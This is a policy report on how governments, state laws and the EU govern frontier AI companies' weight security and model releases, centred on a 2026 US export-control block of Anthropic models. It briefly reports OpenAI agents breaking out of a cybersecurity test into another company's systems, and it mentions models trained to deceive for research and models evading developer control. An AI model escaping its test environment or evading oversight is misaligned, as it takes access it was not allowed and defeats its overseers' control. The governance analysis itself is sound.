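# How outside bodies govern AI companies' security and release decisions

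## What there is to govern, and what an outside body can do

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the limit of current capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of safety practices by outside experts, covers nine leading companies in the United States, China and Europe. Frontier developers make two kinds of decision that affect many people outside the company. They decide how to guard their models against theft, tampering and escape (their security practices), and whether, when, to whom and with which safeguards to make a model available (their release decisions). Governments, evaluators, courts, insurers and watchdog groups now try to influence both, with very different powers.

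### What a developer guards

A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a copied model would cost less than a cent per thousand words or so of output. Training costs have since risen into the billions, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). A thief can also run the copy without the safeguards that the developer imposes on customers.

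Training methods are harder to contain than weights, which fill terabytes and can be kept on a few guarded machines. An engineer can remember a useful idea about training and take it elsewhere. A later RAND report on these "algorithmic insights" finds them scattered across code, documents, messages and human expertise. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard written with security staff from the companies, also includes a model's inputs and outputs among the things to protect. An attacker can plant a hidden flaw by tampering with the inputs, or train an imitation of the model by collecting enough outputs.

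Test environments have to contain the models being tested. Developers check for dangerous abilities by letting a model try, for example, to hack isolated computers, sometimes with its safeguards removed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into another company's systems.

### Where the choices fall in a model's life

A company first decides whether to train a model, and with what defences. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, argue that outside scrutiny should already inform this decision, since outsiders can study smaller models of the same kind to predict what the large one will do.

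The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often before any release. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), a commentary on the industry's defences, lists several kinds of model used internally, including models without safeguards, models that researchers have trained to cheat or deceive so that they can study the behaviour, and models that help to build other models. Outsiders see very little of this. Thiergart and colleagues expect companies close to automating AI research to earn more from using a model internally than from serving it to customers.

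A developer may then try a limited release, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations. General release opens a model to the public. The developer can still withdraw the model while it runs on the developer's own servers. In June 2026, Anthropic had to suspend a newly launched model because the US Commerce Department ordered it to. Nobody can withdraw a model once the developer has published its weights.

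### Five levels of security

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, catalogued 38 ways to steal weights (from phishing to a military takeover of the building) and sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Each security level (SL) is the protection that would probably defeat the corresponding class of attackers. The measures shown for level 5 come from the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues.

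| Level | Attackers it should defeat | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, attack drills by an elite outside team |
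| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Networks with no outside connection, intensive vetting of staff |

RAND (2024) offered the levels as guidance, not as a compliance regime. It noted that companies had not widely adopted its priority measures, though all were feasible within a year. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks level 3 down into 262 controls that a company could put in place in six to twelve months.

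The companies' current security levels are hard to establish. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the lead of the task force behind the level 5 standard said that nobody states the levels publicly and gave a personal estimate instead. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* (2026) adds that the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it.

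That would be thin evidence by itself, but other sources support it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* had already put frontier developers at roughly level 3, while crediting Anthropic with some measures from level 4. Anthropic conceded in its August 2026 risk report, as described in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), that its defences would not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques. It also maintained that no leading developer had reached the level required. So the companies are probably close to a standard that was not designed to stop a capable state.

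Level 5 is further off. The task force wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The task force started with shielded buildings and specially designed chips because these take years to prepare.

### A release has a date, security does not

A company picks a launch day, and an outside body that hears of it in time can ask for tests, demand a change or delay the launch. Security, by contrast, needs continual checking, because new flaws keep appearing and a clean inspection report is soon out of date. Even level 3 calls for continuing penetration testing and frequent checks for intruders. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and its list of badly breached organisations includes American intelligence agencies.

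Delaying a release does little to protect the weights, because they exist once training ends and a thief can take them before the model has any customers. Security and release decisions do sometimes overlap. On the day Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to selected organisations, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach the model. A few security decisions are also tied to a particular time. An outside body could make a large training run, or the construction of a data centre, wait until certain defences are ready. That may be the most practical time to require protections with long lead times.

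### Watching, stopping and holding to account

The power to delay a launch is different from the power to inspect a data centre. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, using terms borrowed from writing on company boards. Control is the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself. They were writing about the supervision of AI systems, but the distinction also applies to AI companies. Prior approval by a regulator is a form of control, and a commission's review a year after launch is a form of oversight. Manheim and Homewood also point out that oversight prevents a failure only if it leads someone to exercise control. An evaluator who finds a dangerous ability a week before launch prevents nothing unless the company, or someone with power over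 it, acts on the finding.

Some outside bodies have a formal mandate, meaning legal authority to inspect, order or punish. Others rely on the company's consent, which can bring deep access quickly, but which the company can also narrow or withdraw. Anderljung and colleagues observe that whoever decides on access can in effect veto the scrutiny. A mandate removes that veto, but the outside body still needs inspectors who understand what they are looking at.

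A body without a mandate can still hold a company to account, at least under the definition that Bovens (2007) developed for European public institutions in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. The paper defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit. The consequences can be a fine, a veto or a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum can impose them. For example, an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may report to a parliament that can.

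Publication alone does not meet Bovens's definition of accountability. Many developers publish a safety and security framework, a written policy on which dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. A forum will need that transparency, but accountability also requires that a specific person or body can question the company and that the company faces consequences for a bad answer.

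### Police patrols and fire alarms

An overseer also has to find out that something is wrong. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, described two ways the US Congress does this with government agencies, and Johnson (2003) quotes their definitions in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, to detect violations and discourage them by its presence. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, bring charges and seek remedies, and it responds when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz found that fire-alarm oversight was more common, and defended it because the people affected do much of the watching, with little effort from Congress.

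Secrecy undermines this. Grossman and Simon (2008), in *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, found that Congress has few outsiders to alert it to problems at intelligence agencies, because the journalists, academics and interest groups who follow the rest of government cannot see what these agencies do. Congress is left to rely mostly on leaks, such as the one behind the 2005 New York Times report on warrantless wiretapping, and agencies punish leakers harshly.

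Much the same divide exists at a frontier developer. Once a model is on sale, many users and researchers can notice its faults. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides in which they say chatbots played a part. Those lawsuits are fire alarms, but they came only after people had died. Hardly anyone outside the company can notice careless storage of weights or a misbehaving internal model, and if a competent thief steals the weights, no victim knows to complain. Anthropic's lapses in March 2026 became known partly because the exposed material, including source code for one of its products, was publicly visible. Alarms about security and internal deployment will therefore mostly depend on employees, and finding the other problems requires patrols.

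### The argument over outside control

The case for outside power starts from who bears the loss. If a company's model weights are stolen, it loses an investment, but the people the thief then attacks also lose, and they had no say in how much the company spent on security. Advocates of light regulation reply that firms already have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe or a Chinese lead. Arnold (2025) describes and rejects this argument in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*. Firms do have these reasons, and Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, as the Israeli news site ynet reported in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). But a firm that weighs only its own losses will do less to protect its weights than the public would want, and rivals that spend less on security can move faster.

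Competition has already led AI companies to back away from promises about release. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do.

Outsiders also cannot check what companies tell them. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of its safety and security goals but redacts some passages, partly to avoid helping attackers. Its employees, its board and the trust that helps govern it receive the full text. The reason for redacting is good, but the public still has to take the company's word. Anderljung and colleagues point to the tobacco companies, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years.

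However, outsiders usually know less than the people they oversee. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart (2011) found that two of the 535 members of one Congress had worked in an intelligence agency. A former Senate committee chairman told her that learning the basics took about half of an eight-year term. AI companies are unlikely to wait that long for their overseers to learn. Poor scrutiny can even do harm by creating false confidence, as when Enron's auditors missed its fraud.

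Delaying a model's release also delays its benefits, and supporters of light regulation argue that it gives up the lead over China that keeps the most powerful systems from the Chinese government. Every outsider with access is another person a spy could recruit or hack, and an inspectorate with notes on every developer's defences would be a valuable target. Oversight is also open to political capture, since a government that can block one company's model could use that power to reward or punish. Johnson describes how the congressional intelligence committees were at first bipartisan in nearly all their decisions, but split along party lines over Nicaragua in the 1980s and more widely in the 1990s.

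These objections do not weigh equally on every arrangement. Delay is mainly a cost of control and hardly arises for a body that only inspects. The risk of leaks grows with what outsiders see, whatever they can order, and political misuse is most worrying where one official can stop a release. So the details of each body matter. Anderljung and colleagues judge an evaluator's independence by who selects and pays it, who sets its scope, who grants access and who decides what happens to the findings. Adding the power to act, and the record, gives six questions to put to any outside body:

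1. What can it see: published documents, a finished model, or internal models and security systems as well?
2. Can it order the company to change something?
3. Can it stop a release?
4. Can it publish what it finds, and who may cut or delay the text?
5. Who appoints its members and pays them?
6. What happened when a real dispute or failure put it to the test?

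## The US government blocks and delays releases, 2026

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back another. An executive order signed at the start of that month had described federal review of AI models as voluntary. Congress has not given any agency the job of approving models, so officials used export law against Anthropic and made a request to OpenAI.

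### The order of June 2

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to design, with developers, a voluntary framework for letting the government examine models early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified American systems, decides which models are "covered frontier models". The director first consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency.

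A participating developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned handover to "other trusted partners". That handover may come well before a public launch. The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold is classified and that officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The order has no procedure for contesting a designation, and under its closing provisions it creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

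A secret designation with no appeal could expose a developer to compulsion under another law, although the order itself attaches no obligations to a designation. One clause rules out reading the section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, pointed out that this clause leaves export controls untouched, and that a model designated for its hacking ability would be a strong candidate for them. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it was ready to use export law against a model.

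### The block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. The government had seen Fable 5 before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together with its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards.

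Researchers at Amazon then found a weakness in those safeguards, and their report reached senior officials. The two sides give different accounts of what followed, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model and that Anthropic refused. He considered the weakness serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said that the weakness had exposed a handful of minor, already known software flaws that other companies' public models could also find.

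The government may have had another motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions reporting that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That account comes from a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and Business Standard ran its report as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched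 both models off for everyone that night.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials the following Monday. Over the next two weeks, the company trained a new filter, which it says stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI has a high opinion of the old safeguards, which the commerce secretary had treated as grounds for a worldwide block.

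Lutnick eased the block on June 26. His second letter, which Tech Policy Press quotes, removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 where the user was an organisation on an attached list, one of its foreign employees or a foreign employee of Anthropic. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the list at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed blocked until June 30, when the department lifted the controls on both models. It returned to users worldwide on July 1, after more than two weeks without public access. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The June 2 order had left out any power to approve models.

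Anthropic made four undertakings as the controls came off:

- It will give designated government partners earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign its own staff to help with the tests.
- It will investigate significant weaknesses and patterns of misuse quickly, tell the government about them and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
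- It will set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government testing.
- It will work with other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The company described these as a mix of existing practice and new proposals, and did not present them as conditions for lifting the block. They contain no penalty for failing to meet them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

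Anthropic also began drafting a scale for rating the severity of safeguard weaknesses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Weaknesses would be rated on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help, how much effort they take to exploit and how easily others could discover them. Had the scale existed on June 12, the two sides could at least have argued about a score, but the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a weakness was, and there was no agreed point at which the government would act.

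### GPT-5.6 goes to approved customers

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before Anthropic's shutdown, and had let the White House preview the model's abilities before launch. On June 24 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

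OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. The model came in three versions, of which Sol is the most powerful. Only about 20 companies could use them at first. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company's participation, while OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. OpenAI did not name the companies. It also wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users.

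Sol had not reached the most serious level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own rules. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests against the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. Officials were therefore applying a stricter test than the company's published one, and they did not publish theirs. The delay may have set OpenAI back less than the headlines suggested, since the company had already planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that the Commerce Department agreed to a wide release in early July.

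OpenAI linked the arrangement to the June 2 order, whose framework did not yet exist. The order did not require OpenAI to agree. But two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had shut down a rival's models after the rival, according to Sacks, refused a request. OpenAI would have had good reason to treat the next request almost as an instruction.

### How export law reaches an AI model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations. When an export requires a licence, the exporter must apply for one and wait for approval. Exporting without the licence can bring civil or criminal penalties.

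Many of these requirements come from a published list of controlled items. The bureau can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a requirement immediately, privately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Lutnick used one against Anthropic, but it covered every foreign person in the world.

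He cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. One is a rule covering items that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worry about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner on that basis, regardless of country or purpose.

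The letter also applied to foreigners inside the United States, where the "deemed export" rule is relevant. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, because people carry what they learn with them. The rule could plausibly cover a Canadian engineer in San Francisco who handles a model's weights, since the weights are the technology itself. Rozenshtein calls this the cleanest fit, but warns that it could shut out researchers needed to fix the problem.

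An ordinary customer never touches the weights. The customer sends a question over the internet to a model hosted on the developer's servers and gets an answer back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* goes through the reasons for doubting that anything has been exported:

- A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that potential access is not a release if it does not reveal the underlying technology.
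- The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown points to three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which companies still rely.
- The regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, which gives Anthropic a further possible defence.

Congress has also acted as if the department lacks this power. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill would add little if the department could already restrict such use.

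One possible reply from the government is that a foreign laboratory can collect enough of a model's answers to train an imitation, so access amounts to release in practice. Anthropic has itself complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. But the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from one to something like its source code. If that laborious reconstruction does not make sharing a program a release of its source code, it is hard to see why training an imitation should make access to a chatbot's answers a release of the model.

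Rozenshtein develops the other reply, that some answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such a tool would plainly have been released, because it went to the user. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not say which controlled items their answers might help to make. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters were failing to stop the dangerous answers, which was in dispute.

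Rozenshtein thought the legal framework plausible on its face, but he was writing on June 15, before Bloomberg published the letter. The later Harvard essay, which takes account of the letter's wording, finds the theory a considerable stretch. The essay's view seems stronger for hosted models, because the department would have to explain away so much of the bureau's own past guidance. The essay also considers whether the president could have used his sanctions powers, under which the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. Those powers can't be used to control "informational materials", a limit that might protect a model's answers.

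Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive set aside. The department lifted the controls a week later, which removed the immediate harm. But it did not have to give up its reading of the law to do so, and it could issue a similar directive again.

Export law is an awkward tool for controlling AI companies. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment that officials can track. This is a serious problem for weights that have already been copied. A hosted model does have a chokepoint, the developer's own servers, and Anthropic cut off access within hours. But export law restricts Americans' access only incidentally. A developer that could verify nationality might have kept serving Americans, however dangerous the model. The June letter also gave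 officials no right to inspect Anthropic's systems or to order better protection for its weights.

### The framework due on August 1

The White House finished its voluntary framework by the deadline but kept it private. Outsiders had expected to read it because the order classified the benchmark and its threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that the framework being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the finished text with invited companies, while uninvited companies and allied governments had to guess its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

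People briefed at those meetings described parts of the framework to the press. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, the models would stay in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access. Officials from various parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

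The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, even though a review before release would matter most for these because nobody can withdraw them afterward. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That saves effort on versions that will change, but the government learns little about models a company has been using internally for months. If no office is in charge, a developer that disagrees with a finding may struggle to find out whom to persuade.

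Keeping the thresholds and test questions secret is easy to defend, because developers could train a model to score just under a published threshold and the questions might help attackers. Neither reason applies to the rules on confidentiality, the timetable or the choice of trusted partners. Semafor reported concern that firms left out of the briefings might stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about how the reviews worked. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

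Secrecy also favours large companies. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the previews, so the largest firms could plan around rules their competitors had never seen. In a letter to Trump dated September 9, a coalition of more than 25 organisations from left and right asked for the framework to be published. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) posted the letter online. The framework was still private on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

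### Speed against procedure

The best argument for the June 12 letter is that someone had to act before the facts were settled. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives an export lawyer's version of this argument. If officials believed that a weakness could put serious hacking abilities in foreign hands, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. A public rulemaking would have been far too slow. The weakness was real, Anthropic improved its safeguards, and the models came back within weeks. Amazon's part also shows that an outsider's warning can prompt action on a model already on public sale, at least when the outsider has skilled researchers and can reach senior officials.

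Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment finds unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated that position in its June 12 statement but complained that the directive had not followed a transparent, fair process.

Later evidence weakens the case that this was an emergency. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from OpenAI and a Chinese developer, and reported that many found the same flaws. In the one case where Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so officials with access to the Amazon report could have checked the claim. CAISI's reported opinion of the safeguards supports the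 same conclusion. The Commerce Department declined to comment. On the public evidence, the letter probably prevented little harm.

Customers around the world lost a working product without warning, and the Glasswing partners lost a tool they were using for defence. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to all developers would halt nearly all new releases, because none can make safeguards that never fail. Without a published standard, other developers could not tell whether the government agreed.

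The need for speed can excuse a letter sent without reasons on a Friday evening, but it does not explain why developers still had no public standard to work from when the block ended eighteen days later. Just Security suggested that the department issue guidance on the threat, the steps needed to remove it and the likelihood of similar action against other models. Mayer Brown pointed to a holding category in the export rules through which the bureau could publish technical thresholds for models of concern. Either would have helped other developers judge whether their models were at risk of similar action. Hoefer describes the alternative, in which each enforcement action sets a precedent and the precedents become a rule without debate.

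Officials approved about 20 companies to use GPT-5.6 and roughly 100 organisations to use Mythos 5. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable to any company with systems to protect, but rivals left off the list had no published criteria to meet. Giving defenders a head start is sensible, but the selection would be easier to trust if the government explained how a hospital or a small bank could qualify.

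### Was the overseer impartial?

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when Lutnick wrote to it. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which effectively blacklisted it. When the government imposed the export controls, the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to exclude the company.

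Courts have divided over the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

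These events do not prove that the Commerce Department acted out of hostility. The complaint came from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies its computing power and had little to gain from hurting it. Rozenshtein wrote in mid-June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, but within two weeks it had restricted GPT-5.6 as well. The government still treated the two companies unequally. OpenAI received a request before its launch and kept some customers, while Anthropic received a legal threat after its launch and lost them all. Timing explains part of that difference, and Anthropic's alleged refusal to act may explain some of it too. The government published no reasons for either decision, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference came from Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon.

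In September the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The stated purpose was to ensure that American models were secure before partners received them. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

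The institute is the best-funded government body of its kind and had helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. Keeping a model from a second, independent tester before release removes a check on the American government's own judgement, though it may be reasonable for the government to review the model first. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The administration had thus changed the companies' access to a foreign tester twice in three weeks through private messages, without needing a published order.

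Another request became public in early December, after OpenAI and Anthropic told the government they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). On December 3, officials and the companies repeated the government's view that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies' joint statement two days later described restricted access to the findings and new safeguards but did not announce a pause.

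There are good reasons to keep such findings quiet while engineers replace the vulnerable systems. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that others do not know about. Its director also decides which models the June order covers, using a threshold that the public cannot see.

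## Laws that require a published framework: California, New York and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union regulate frontier developers through public laws, whereas the threshold that brings a model under the June 2 order is secret. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a large developer to publish and follow its own safety and security framework. The EU's AI Act imposes similar duties, and the European Commission's AI Office can also test a model and demand its withdrawal. None of these laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

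California adopted this approach after a more ambitious bill failed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, and then convened experts to design a policy. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. She signed the final version in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

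### Which companies the laws cover

The enacted text of SB 53, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same definitions for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

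Only large developers have to write a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents, but the main penalty clauses in both laws name only the large ones. A laboratory that built a huge model with investors' money and sold nothing would not have to write a framework, even if it used the model internally for years.

The AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever their headquarters are. It imposes heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet the Act's duties. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

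Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in another way that it does.

### Weights, internal use and release

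SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. Three of them bear directly on security and release decisions:

- **Weights:** the cybersecurity practices that protect "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer, whether by insiders or outsiders.
- **Internal deployment:** how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
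- **Release:** how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or to use it extensively inside the company.

Both state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

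Neither state sets a minimum level of security or says which test result should stop a launch. A company whose defences would stop only opportunistic hackers could comply by describing them accurately.

California and New York word their framework requirements slightly differently, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the required frameworks identical. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. One document will probably satisfy both states, but New York's regulator has a better basis for objecting to a vague one.

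The states also require documents about particular models. By the time a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state must agree to it. These summaries give officials some information on models that the public may never hear about, though the company decides what goes into the assessments.

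The European code is more demanding. Its signatories must specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. They may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, though they write the criteria for that themselves. They must also report to the AI Office on each model they put on the market. They must give the AI Office their full framework but need to publish only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. The public may therefore learn less than it would in California, although the regulator learns more.

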